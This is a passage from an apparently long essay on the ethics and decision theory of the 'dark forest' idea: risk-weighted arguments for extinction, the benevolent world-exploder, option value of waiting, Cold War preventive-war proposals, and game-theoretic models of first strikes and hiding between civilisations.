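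Pettigrew does not want anyone to fund human extinction. The version published in *The Monist* in 2024 presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism. Pettigrew suspects that the argument contains a mistake but cannot say where.

### Whose attitude to risk?

The fifth premise is the easiest to doubt. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that if your attitude to risk is only a personal judgement about how to pursue your goals, it has little to do with what is good for you. Others then have little reason to adopt it, unless they are your legal proxy or elected representative. They think a duty not to expose people to serious risks of harm without their consent explains the hikers case more simply. This duty also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient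 is.

If we must consult the attitudes to risk of everyone we might harm, that includes the people on the stranger's planet. A successful strike would certainly kill them, whereas they might survive if we hold back. A principle that gives extra weight to cautious people is therefore unlikely to justify attacking them.

A further difficulty is that our choices affect who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child during their turbulent twenties or wait until their thirties and have a different child. The first child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to dislike risk. The second would be sure of a satisfying life but would grow up to love risk. Either choice is wrong by the risk attitude the parent is supposed to respect, because the first child's caution implies that they should have waited, and the second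 child's taste for risk implies that they should not have.

Pettigrew partly anticipates this and suggests that we should at least avoid a risk if every population that might exist would, taken as a whole, be too cautious to accept it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will often hold. Even if every possible population disliked risk, some would dislike it more than others, and similar puzzles would arise again.

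Mogensen argues that Pettigrew also takes people's attitudes to risk into account in the wrong way. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and applies a shared attitude to risk to the totals. We could instead ask how good each option is for each person, given that person's own attitude to risk, and then combine the answers. Suppose two people both have Allais's preferences. One policy gives the first person gamble B and the second gamble C, while the other gives the first person A and the second D. Both people prefer the first policy. But whichever ticket is drawn, the two policies pay out the same sums, only to different people, so Pettigrew's method treats the policies as equally good. It is hard to see how this respects the two people's attitudes to risk.

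Pettigrew replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we must justify to others the attitude to risk we use, not the choice it leads to. Utilitarians have already decided that total welfare is what matters. Their theory doesn't settle how to handle risk, so they can consult other people about that and nothing else. Mogensen answers that a duty to consult people must rest on respect for them, and a utilitarian who cares only about good outcomes has no place for such a duty. This is a serious problem for Pettigrew, because he addresses his argument to such utilitarians.

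Applying Buchak's formula to each person separately would not fix the argument either. The formula requires knowing how well off a person is in every possible outcome. Mogensen points out that people have no level of welfare in outcomes where they never exist, and there are such outcomes for almost everyone with a stake in humanity's long-term future. Without the fifth premise, Pettigrew's argument applies only to donors who are themselves risk-averse.

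### Would working for extinction reduce the risk?

Even those donors have better options. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given cut in the chance of a miserable future is better if it makes good futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh therefore suggest working directly against what could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. This would also help people alive now.

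They also doubt that a quiet end is possible. A voluntary one would require everyone to stop having children, with no accidental births. Realistic attempts would involve nuclear or biological weapons or runaway climate change, and if these failed to kill everyone, they could leave the survivors in the kind of world the donor feared. Like a strike on an armed stranger, the plan looks cautious only if we assume it works.

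Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which we might want to eliminate life on another planet for its own good. There is a 70 per cent chance that civilisations everywhere become utopias and a 30 per cent chance that they all become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and a dead planet 0. At *k* = 2, letting a civilisation continue is worth −100 + 200 × 0.7², or −2, so extinction, at 0, is slightly better. We can end our own civilisation now, or wait to see whether we can develop a way to prevent one from arising on a neighbouring planet. There is a 50 per cent chance that we can.

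By the formula, ending ourselves now is better than waiting, even though waiting might let us spare the other planet, as well as our own, a gamble that is worse than extinction. Ending ourselves now is worth −2. If we wait, there is a 15 per cent chance that the other planet becomes a dystopia, a 50 per cent chance that we keep it lifeless and a 35 per cent chance that it becomes a utopia. That prospect is worth −100 + 100 × 0.85² + 100 × 0.35², or −15.5.

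Waiting replaces a possible gamble worth −2 with a possible 0, yet the formula gives the whole prospect a lower value. This is another result of violating independence. The new middle outcome reduces the weight of utopia from 0.49 to about 0.12, while the weight of dystopia falls only from 0.51 to about 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is a good enough reason to give up the theory, but it shows that risk aversion can be a poor guide to deciding whether to remove a risk.

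### The benevolent world-exploder

A much older argument for extinction does not depend on risk. *Negative utilitarianism* holds that our only duty is to minimise suffering. In *Negative utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent all future human suffering, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have to use it. Most people would think this wicked. Smart asked whether such a "benevolent world-exploder" would be the saviour of mankind, and of the animals too. According to the philosopher Simon Knutsson, Ingemar Hedenius had already raised the same problem in Swedish in 1955, as an objection to his own view that no amount of good can make up for some evils.

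Smart was responding to the philosopher Karl Popper, who combined a concern to reduce suffering with principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny. Smart thought these extra principles would not fully remove the conflict.

The world-exploder is closer to the risk minimiser than to Pettigrew's donor, who counts happiness as well as suffering and would choose survival if indifferent to risk. The world-exploder and the risk minimiser each consider one kind of harm and let nothing else outweigh it. But the risk minimiser destroys others to stay alive, while the world-exploder has no reason to spare anyone, including itself. If its weapon had enough range, it would have to destroy every planet where anything suffers, whether or not the inhabitants were a threat.

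Negative utilitarians reply that their critics have a similar problem. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, would also require us to kill everyone if we could replace them with sufficiently happier beings. Anyone who prefers the traditional view because of the world-exploder must explain why killing and replacing everyone is less objectionable. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* notes that Johan Gustafsson, a critic of the negative view, accepts that many common objections to it have counterparts against the traditional view, and so do little to decide between the two. The reply also claims that the traditional view has the worse counterexamples.

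This is a good answer to a traditional utilitarian, but it doesn't make the world-exploder less alarming. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to kill peaceful people can reject both theories. The replacement problem also gives a traditional utilitarian a possible reason to strike neighbours known to be harmless. A civilisation that expected its own colonists to be much happier than its neighbours could conclude that it ought to destroy the neighbours and settle their planet.

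## Waiting, irreversible acts and option value

So far we have compared striking the stranger with never striking it. But a civilisation can also wait and strike later if it needs to, while destroying a people is irreversible. *Option value* is what we gain by keeping a choice open until we know more. It can make waiting better than striking now, even when striking now has a higher expected value than never striking.

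### An act must beat waiting

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered activities that cause an uncertain amount of environmental damage. They showed that in some important cases this uncertainty lowers the net benefit of the activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it.

Waiting can be the better choice even for someone who does not dislike risk. If we preserve a valley and later find that it is worth little, we can still build a dam there, but once we build the dam, we cannot restore the valley, even if we later find that it was precious. Someone who compares only "build now" with "never build" leaves out the option of building later, which may be better than both.

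Henry (1974) studied a similar problem, a plan for a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that a planner who treats every uncertain quantity as if it were certain to equal its expected value will make irreversible decisions too often, even if society is indifferent to risk.

The argument for waiting requires a prospect of learning as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. The OECD uses the term *quasi-option value* for the value of the information we gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. If we will never learn anything more, delay has no quasi-option value. Under the rule in Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, investors should commit to a project only when deferring it costs more than the information is expected to be worth.

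### Waiting to learn about the stranger

Let *p* be 0.4, which is high enough that a sure strike has a lower expected loss than permanent peace. Suppose we can also wait for free and perfect information about the stranger, but a hostile stranger has a 10 per cent chance of destroying us before the information arrives.

| Policy | Loss if hostile (0.4) | Loss if peaceful (0.6) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
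| Never strike | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Strike now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait, then strike only if hostile | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30 = 37 | 0 | 14.8 |

On average, we lose less than half as much by waiting as by striking now. If the stranger is peaceful, waiting avoids a needless strike, which saves 0.6 × 30, or 18. But a hostile stranger may strike first, in which case we lose 100 instead of 30. That risk adds 0.4 × 0.1 × 70, or 2.8, to the expected loss.

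If *d* is the chance that a hostile stranger destroys us before we learn the truth, waiting is better than striking now as long as 28 × *d* is less than 18, which means *d* is below about 64 per cent. This threshold falls as hostility becomes more likely.

| Probability of hostility | Strike now only if *d* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | Never |
| 0.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 4.8% |
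| 0.99 | 0.4% |

Gathering information usually adds to the loss. If we need a probe that adds 5, waiting has an expected loss of 19.8, and the limit on *d* at *p* = 0.4 drops from 64 to 46 per cent. If *d* is 10 per cent, getting perfect information could add up to 15.2 before a strike became the better choice.

An unreliable test is worth less than a reliable one, but it can still be useful. With *d* still at 10 per cent, a free test that is right 80 per cent of the time leaves an expected loss of 23.4, because we sometimes spare an enemy and sometimes destroy a friend. Waiting is better than striking now if the test is right more than about 65 per cent of the time. Below about 58 per cent, the test is worthless, because we would do best to strike whatever the result.

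Hostile strangers may also pretend to be peaceful. If peaceful strangers always pass the test, waiting remains the better choice as long as fewer than about 60 per cent of hostile ones can pass it too. In Liu's chain of suspicion, all hostile strangers can pass, so waiting is useful only if we can learn from something harder to fake, such as how the stranger has treated its other neighbours.

The 14.8 also depends on a convenient assumption about time. The attack may come far in the future, and observation cannot show what the stranger's descendants will want in ten thousand years. A realistic policy of waiting would mean watching indefinitely and reassessing, as evidence came in, whether *p* and *d* were high enough to justify a strike.

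### When the prospect of learning justifies acting sooner

Option value can support precaution, even though it seems to be a reason for delay. If scientists will soon know more about a danger, we can "learn then act" or "act then learn". In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model a society that consumes a good which may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on total consumption over two periods, and between the periods scientists report on how toxic the good is. They ask whether the society should consume less in the first period if it expects a more informative report.

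The report has two opposing effects on current consumption. It lets society choose its later consumption more wisely, so people can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But people will also respond more strongly to a more informative report, for instance by consuming heavily after good news, which makes their future more variable. Economists call the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier *prudence*. A prudent society responds to the more variable future by consuming less now.

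For a utility function *v*, which gives the value of each level of consumption, absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Risk aversion here means that extra consumption is worth less the more one already has, whereas in Buchak's theory it means giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Gollier and colleagues prove that better information reduces early consumption only if

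*P* ≥ 2*A*.

This condition is sufficient if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if *v* belongs to the standard HARA (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion) family. For any *v* outside that family, better information leads to more consumption now in some cases and less in others.

In the common case where relative risk aversion is a constant, *γ*, the condition is that *γ* is at most 1. When *γ* is 1, the prospect of information makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of *γ* from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may not hold. In their simulation with *γ* = 0.5, moving from an uninformative report to a fairly informative one cuts early consumption from 10 to 4. If society also cannot remove the toxin already in the environment, consumption falls below 2, because consuming less now keeps more choices open later. At *γ* = 2, the two effects oppose each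 other, and better information can either raise or lower early consumption.

This is a respectable economic argument for precaution, but it gives little support to a strike. The precaution in the model is to consume less for a while, which society can stop doing if the news is good. Keeping quiet and building shelters are similar precautions. A strike is irreversible, so learning afterwards that the stranger was harmless would not help.

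### Extinction cannot be undone either

A defender of striking can reply that waiting may be irreversible too. If the stranger attacks while we are studying it, we will never make another choice. Economists found the same problem with pollution. Gollier and colleagues discuss Charles Kolstad's observation that money sunk in pollution control is hard to recover if the damage proves small, and pollution is hard to remove if the damage proves large. They also cite a model of global warming in which irreversibility can be a reason for higher emissions now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the usual case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but identifies conditions under which it fails.

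Whether to strike now depends on how fast the danger grows compared with how fast we learn, not only on the fact that a strike is final. Suppose that each year a hostile stranger has a constant small chance of attacking, and we have a constant small chance of discovering the truth. At *p* = 0.4, the 64 per cent limit means that striking now is better only if the yearly chance of attack is more than 1.8 times the yearly chance of discovery. If the two chances are equal, *d* is 50 per cent, which is below the limit, so we should wait.

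Liu's technological explosion adds a second danger. A hostile stranger that is weak today may be too strong to destroy by the time we know what it wants. In the calculation, this counts the same as an early attack, because we lose 100 either way. If the stranger has a 10 per cent chance of attacking before we learn the truth, and otherwise has a 50 per cent chance of becoming too strong to destroy, *d* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent. Waiting is still slightly better, but striking now is better if the chance of the stranger becoming too strong is above about 60 per cent.

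This is a real argument for haste, and it is strongest when we have good reason to think that *p* is high, but it is easy to overuse. A society that can go from radio to starships within two centuries may do so while our weapon is on its way, so launching early does not guarantee an easy target. And if *p* is 0.3 or less, the risk of losing the chance to strike cannot make striking now better than waiting, because never striking would already be at least as good. The elimination policy covers countless unknown societies for which *p* is that low.

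A strict risk minimiser gives no weight to the saving of 18, since it comes from avoiding needless strikes. If the weapon always works, striking now leaves no risk from this stranger, while waiting leaves a risk of 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 per cent. But if the weapon can fail and any survivors would destroy us, waiting also avoids some risk because we attack less often. With a failure rate of *f*, the chance of extinction is *f* if we strike now and 0.04 + 0.36 × *f* if we wait. Even a risk minimiser should then wait if the weapon fails more than 6.25 per cent of the time.

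### Between a strike and doing nothing

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility and the option value we retain are both matters of degree. Delay can gradually reduce the benefits of an act or miss the best moment for it, so it is worth looking for steps that slow the danger while we wait and learn.

Watching with telescopes is the mildest of these because it need not reveal us. A probe might, and a stranger who notices it may become more hostile. Hiding lowers *d* directly, because a stranger that has never heard of us cannot aim at us. It also leaves us free to broadcast later, whereas we cannot recall a signal once we send it. But we can't ask questions while hiding, so we may learn more slowly.

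Defence can change the decision even when time is short. At *p* = 0.4 and *d* = 70 per cent, waiting has an expected loss of 31.6, so striking now, with a loss of 30, is slightly better. If building shelters and distant colonies adds 3 to the expected loss but halves *d* to 35 per cent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 24.8. The shelters and colonies would also protect us from asteroids and from strangers we have not detected. Deterrence, the threat to retaliate if attacked, may lower *d* as well, but it works only if the stranger knows about us and believes the threat.

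It may even be possible to launch a weapon and keep the option of calling it off. A weapon travelling at half the speed of light would take 200 years to reach a target 100 light years away, and a radio signal sent in the first 100 years would catch up with the weapon before it arrived. We could therefore keep watching for a century before the launch became irreversible. The plan is still dangerous because the cancelling signal could fail, or the stranger might see the weapon coming and fire back. A weapon travelling at close to the speed of light would leave us almost no time to change our minds.

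All these measures have drawbacks and may fail, so a strike may sometimes be justified. But it has to be better than the best of them, and someone who asks "why take a risk?" is comparing it only with doing nothing.

### The proposals to attack the Soviet Union

American leaders faced a version of this choice in the early Cold War. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949, and anyone who expected a nuclear war had the same reason to fight it early, before the Soviet Union caught up. But these leaders knew far more about the Soviet Union than we would know about an alien civilisation, and most of them were not proposing to destroy a whole people.

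According to Gentile, a historian of American air power, the idea of striking first at an enemy that seemed to be preparing a strategic air attack became widespread among military planners after 1945. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force commander Curtis LeMay and others proposed a first strike. President Truman refused, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Uncovering the Real Dr. Strangeloves* recounts, but the Air Force kept planning an attack in which 133 bombs would destroy 70 Soviet cities within 30 days.

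John von Neumann, the founder of game theory, was among the most impatient advocates. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* quotes a remark he reportedly made in 1950, that if others said to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask "Why not bomb them today?" He was certain that the two powers would fight a nuclear war. If *p* is 1, we have nothing to learn about the stranger's intentions, and waiting only gives it time to attack or grow. Von Neumann's haste followed from his certainty, which was the weak point in his reasoning.

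Some officials made the case in public. Time's *Background For War* reported that the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, had suggested considering "a war of aggression for peace", and that the Air Force had suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for a similar proposal. In 1953, a committee under the retired general James Doolittle recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms on nuclear weapons or face attack. President Eisenhower quickly rejected the idea, but it came up again in a Joint Chiefs of Staff study the following spring, as Gilbert describes in *Preempt or Prevent*.

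The proposals failed for several reasons. Gentile notes that Americans had a strong ideal of never striking first, so leaders often hinted at preventive war instead of openly advocating it. Others thought the danger was smaller. The diplomat George Kennan, for example, thought Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler had been. Some also doubted that an attack was practical, because in the late 1940s the United States had few bombs and no settled plan for using them. Eisenhower objected to the whole idea in a 1950 speech quoted in *Project Solarium III*, complaining that nobody had explained "how war prevents war". An attack would have immediately caused much of the destruction it was supposed to prevent.

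Ignoring von Neumann was probably a good decision, but the fact that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war is weak evidence for this, because reckless gambles sometimes pay off. Scientific American concludes from that outcome that we now know the decision was good. It also reports the physicist David Gross's estimate that the risk of nuclear war was about 1 per cent a year before it recently rose to about 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war in the 40 years after the first Soviet test would have been about 33 per cent. Peace would still have been the most likely result, but that risk is above the 30 per cent at which a strike is better than never striking in the running example.

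The outcome refutes the claim that nuclear war was certain to come during the Cold War, but it is much less informative about lower estimates. Someone who thought at the start that the total risk was equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent should afterwards give about 67 per cent credence to the lower figure. There is also survivorship bias, because if a war had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count it as evidence against waiting.

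The better reason to think Truman and Eisenhower chose well rests on what they knew at the time. They were uncertain whether war would come, a first strike was certain to kill enormous numbers of people, and each year of peace gave them more evidence about whether the two sides could live together. But as they waited, the Soviet arsenal grew until the United States could no longer hope to attack without a devastating reply, so the advocates of preventive war were right that the opportunity to strike was disappearing.

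### Does survival keep our options open?

Someone might use option value to argue for putting our own survival first, because extinction is irreversible and a civilisation that survives can still decide to end itself later. On this argument, if we don't know whether our future will be good, as in Pettigrew's case for a quiet end, we should stay alive and let better-informed descendants choose.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept that survival has some option value but think it is moderate. They consider whether our descendants should settle space, which could spread either happiness or suffering. Leaving the decision to our descendants helps only if they have better values than we do, understand the consequences better, or are more willing and able to act on moral reasons. Our descendants would also have to be coordinated enough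 to stop every group that wanted to settle space anyway. Descendants this wise would probably settle space fairly well. Most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious rulers, who would not refrain from settling it.

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects several versions of this objection. In one, Lukas Gloor argues that relying on later generations protects us when careful and compassionate people are in charge, which is the case where we least need protection. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that settlements separated by astronomical distances may be unable to coordinate on anything. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* likewise argues that survival does not ensure that wise people will make the later decisions.

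The value of survival depends heavily on how likely our descendants would be to end a bad future. Suppose our future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, so that its expected value is 0. If our descendants would always end a bad future at the start, survival is worth 50. If they would do so only one time in ten, it is worth 5. Brauner and Grosse-Holz get a similarly modest option value of 0.07 from their own model, when the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. They still favour reducing the risk of extinction, mainly for other reasons. Gloor also grants that option value makes survival more important, partly because our descendants will know more about the world, but does not think option value is enough to settle what our priorities should be.

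The same doubt applies to waiting before a strike. The figure of 14.8 holds only if whoever receives the information uses it well, and our government may be more aggressive by then. If our successors might destroy even a stranger they knew to be peaceful, waiting is worth less. But with *p* at 0.4 and *d* at 10 per cent, they would have to do so more than 84 per cent of the time for striking now to be better.

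## Two civilisations that fear each other

So far the stranger has been either hostile or peaceful, whatever it believed about us. But a stranger that can reason may find the dark forest argument as persuasive as we do. Even if it would much prefer peace, it may strike because it expects us to strike, and we may strike because we expect it to.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Schelling calls this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

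Two parties are in a *Hobbesian trap* if such fear makes them attack even though both would prefer peace. It is named after Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people with no common ruler have reason to attack each other out of fear. His remedy was to set up a ruler, but civilisations light years apart could hardly do that.

### Does fear multiply?

Schelling asked whether this circle of suspicion could turn a small risk of attack into a large one. In one example, peace is worth 1 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Both sides therefore prefer peace to a successful surprise attack. But each has a known chance *m* of attacking anyway, through error or madness.

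If we hold back, we can expect (1 − *m*) − 0.5 × *m*. If we attack, we can expect 0.5 × (1 − *m*). Holding back is better as long as *m* is below 0.5. More generally, if winning by surprise is worth *h*, the condition is

*m* < 1 − *h*.

At *m* = 0.2, each side can see that it should hold back and that the other side has reached the same conclusion, so the chance of an attack stays at the original 20 per cent. At *m* = 0.6, each does better by attacking, so both attack. In this model, the chance of an attack either stays where it started or jumps to certainty, rather than rising gradually as fear builds.

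Fear can build up if people react to it without calculating. A householder who sees the burglar's hand shake may grip the gun more tightly, which frightens the burglar further. Schelling finds a more deliberate version of this process in warning systems. A radar crew can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or the reverse. If we become more afraid of an attack, we tell the crew to act on weaker evidence, which makes us more likely to attack by mistake. The other side then has a reason to lower its own standard of evidence. Astronomers watching a nearby star for the flash of a launch would face the same problem.

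Making surprise harder can help both sides. If an attack achieves surprise with probability *s*, the condition for peace becomes *m* < 1 − *s* × *h*. When *h* is 0.5, lowering *s* from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit on *m* from 0.5 to 0.75. We can therefore benefit from visibly weakening our own ability to surprise the other side. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

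In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed a wider version of this problem, the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell which of the two a state is preparing for. The ships in *The Killing Star* would create both conditions because they double as bombs.

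### First contact without a common language

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that first contact with another civilisation could become a Hobbesian trap because the two sides, unlike the householder and the burglar, would be unable to talk. People who favour Active SETI, the deliberate sending of messages to the stars, usually assume that any recipient could decode them. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt this because, on an influential view in philosophy, words get their meaning from how speakers use them in a particular context. A linguist can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers and watching what they do as they talk, but two civilisations that only exchange signals share no such context.

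Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to human survival, and that even knowing where another civilisation lives would be dangerous if the knowledge spread.

The language barrier may matter less than this suggests. Even a perfect translation would not end the chain of suspicion, because enemies can promise peace too. Some actions need no translation, and *Dark Forest Theory* considers costly signals of this kind, such as giving away resources or irreversibly disarming. Such a signal can separate friends from enemies if a peaceful sender loses no more by sending it than trust is worth, and a hostile sender loses at least that much. For example, if trust is worth 20 to either sender, the signal would work if the peaceful one lost 15 by sending it and the hostile one lost 25. Disarming might fit this pattern, because a civilisation that plans to attack loses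 more by giving up its weapons. But we would have to verify the disarmament from light years away, without knowing what other weapons the sender had kept.

### When is it better to strike first?

*Dark Forest Theory* models two civilisations that have located each other. Since Liu's two axioms do not justify a strike by themselves, the article adds five conditions:

1. No higher authority can enforce agreements.
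2. Neither side can verify the other's intentions.
3. No message travels faster than light.
4. A weak civilisation may become powerful before anyone can check on it.
5. Striking first can, in some circumstances, improve the attacker's chance of survival.

The third condition is less decisive than it looks, because the effect of delay depends on how patient the two sides are. Suppose that in each round of dealings, mutual restraint is worth 3 to us, attacking a peaceful partner is worth 4 and mutual attack is worth 1. If any attack leads to permanent conflict, restraint is better as long as we value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. With two hundred years between rounds, that means discounting the future by at most about 0.55 per cent a year. A very long-lived civilisation might well be that patient. But a civilisation that has been destroyed has no next round, so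 this reasoning applies better to raids and broken treaties than to strikes meant to destroy.

For a destructive strike, let *r* be the chance that the stranger strikes us, for whatever reason, and let *q* now be the chance that a strike succeeds, which is the same for both sides. *M* is the loss from our extinction and *K* is the loss from striking.

If we wait, our expected loss is *r* × *q* × *M*. If we strike, we lose *K*, and there is a 1 − *q* chance that the strike fails. The target then fires back and destroys us with probability *q*. Our expected loss is therefore (1 − *q*) × *q* × *M* + *K*. Striking is better only if

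*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

The table gives this threshold for *K* = 30.

| Chance that a strike succeeds (*q*) | *M* = 100 | *M* = 1,000 | *M* without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | Never strike | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The first entry is the break-even point of the running example, in which a strike always works. With a weapon that works 90 per cent of the time, a strike is justified only if we think an attack is at least 43 per cent likely. With one that works half the time, the formula gives 1.1, so a strike would not be justified even if the stranger were certain to attack. At these values, a strike can be justified only if *q* is above about 55 per cent.

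The last column shows what happens if we regard extinction as far worse than anything else. The threshold falls, but never below 1 − *q*, the chance that our weapon fails, because a larger *M* adds equally to the harm of being struck and the harm of provoking a reply by missing. A risk minimiser already faced this limit. The threat to our survival is therefore not enough to justify a strike; the stranger must also be likelier to attack than our weapon is to fail.

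### The chain of suspicion can stop

A defender of striking may reply that the chain of suspicion makes *r* high even if hardly anyone is hostile, and a simple calculation seems to support this.

Let *p* be the chance that the stranger will strike regardless of what it believes about us. Suppose that a peaceful stranger is as likely to strike as it thinks we are. If *p* is 0.1, the chance of attack is first 0.1, then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, then 0.271. After ten such steps it is about 0.69, and after fifty it is more than 0.99. Even if *p* were one in a billion, the chance would eventually approach certainty, and the elimination policy would have the support it has lacked so far.

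*Dark Forest Theory* once made this argument but withdrew it in a September 2026 revision. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes, without saying so, that 10 per cent of peaceful civilisations would strike at a 10 per cent risk of attack, 1 per cent at a 1 per cent risk, and so on. Nothing in the axioms or the five conditions implies this. If peaceful civilisations calculate as we have just done, and all have *K* = 30, *M* = 100 and *q* = 0.9, none will strike until *r* is above 0.43. Starting from *p* = 0.1, the chain stops at once, because a peaceful stranger has no reason to strike and can see that we have none. If *p* were 0.5, every peaceful civilisation would immediately have a reason to strike, and *r* would jump to 1. Schelling found the same all-or-nothing result.

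The chain can also stop partway if civilisations differ. Suppose that half of the peaceful ones would strike at a 5 per cent risk, and the rest only at 70 per cent. From *p* = 0.1, the more nervous half raises *r* to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. That is below the calmer half's threshold, so *r* stays there. If the calmer half's threshold were 50 per cent, they would strike too, and *r* would rise to 1. How far *r* rises therefore depends on how much risk other civilisations would tolerate before striking, and we have no evidence about that.

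### Peace and war can both sustain themselves

Even if the chain stops, two peaceful civilisations may still end up at war. With *q* = 0.9, *K* = 30 and *M* = 100, our expected losses are as follows.

| | Stranger strikes | Stranger waits |
|---|---|---|
| We strike | 39 | 39 |
| We wait | 90 | 0 |

We should wait if we expect the stranger to wait, and strike if we expect it to strike. The stranger faces the same losses, so there are two *equilibria*, peace and war, meaning pairs of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each may settle for a hare if he doubts the other. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does.

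Peace is better for both sides here, but waiting is risky because the other side might strike. An act is *risk-dominant* if it is the better choice when we think a peaceful stranger is equally likely to strike or wait. In the table, waiting has an expected loss of 45 at even odds and striking has an expected loss of 39, so striking is risk-dominant, which is the situation Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis fear.

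The result depends heavily on the weapon. If *p* is 0.1 and the odds about the peaceful strangers are even, *r* is 0.55. Striking is then risk-dominant only if *q* is above about 82 per cent, or above 45 per cent if *M* is extremely large.

A theorem that the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proved in 1993 gives a reason to assume even odds. Suppose that each side has a slightly inaccurate estimate of how well weapons work, and strikes if its estimate is above some level. A civilisation whose estimate is exactly at that level should think the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. It therefore sees a 50% chance that the other side will strike, which is enough to push both sides towards the risk-dominant choice.

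This result requires two strangers to know a lot about each other. Each must know what game the other thinks it is playing and roughly how the errors in their estimates arise. Without that knowledge, we may have no reason to settle on even odds. If we think a peaceful stranger is only 30 per cent likely to strike, *r* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, which is below the threshold of 0.43, so we should wait.

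With the same numbers, if more than about 37 per cent of peaceful civilisations strike, the rest do better by striking too. Below that tipping point, strikers do worse than their neighbours. In a simple model of evolution where successful strategies spread, striking takes over if it starts above the tipping point and dies out if it starts below. The forum post's prediction that only killers will be left therefore holds only if there are many killers to start with. Each civilisation that adopts an elimination policy also gives the others more reason to adopt one.

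### The case for hiding is stronger

In the same model, hiding is easier to justify than striking. Suppose broadcasting raises our chance of being found from 1 to 21 per cent. If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.9, being found adds 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percentage points, to our risk of destruction, even if every peaceful civilisation leaves us alone. The expected loss from broadcasting is 0.2 × 0.09 × 100, or 1.8. We should hide if this loss is greater than the benefits of contact plus any other disadvantages of hiding.

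If we raise *M* from 100 to 10,000, the expected loss from broadcasting rises from 1.8 to 180. Unlike the threshold for striking, the threshold for hiding has no floor, because in this model hiding cannot itself get us killed. The case for hiding doesn't depend on good weapons either, since the expected loss from broadcasting is still 1 when *q* = 0.5 and *M* = 100.

*Broadcasting in the Dark Forest*, an earlier paper with a simpler model, supports the same caution. A species that broadcasts may gain resources by bargaining with whoever answers, or may meet a more advanced species and be wiped out. If it treats annihilation as an infinite loss, it should never broadcast. But the model assumes that hiding is perfectly safe. If hiding also carries some risk of annihilation, treating annihilation as an infinite loss no longer helps the species choose, as with Smith's three drugs.

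Hiding also rules out deterrence. In their analysis of Liu's trilogy, Navarro and Pereau treat deterrence as a separate game, alongside a survival game, a first contact game and a "big bang" game.

### Both sides cannot strike first

In the table of losses, our expected loss if we strike is 39 whether or not the stranger also means to strike. This assumes that whoever decides to strike always strikes first, which cannot be true when both sides decide to strike.

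Suppose instead that weapons never fail and that, if both sides decide to strike, each has an even chance of being first. Our strike then prevents only half of the attacks that would otherwise occur. Striking has an expected loss of 30 + 50 × *r*, compared with 100 × *r* for waiting, so the threshold doubles from 0.30 to 0.60.

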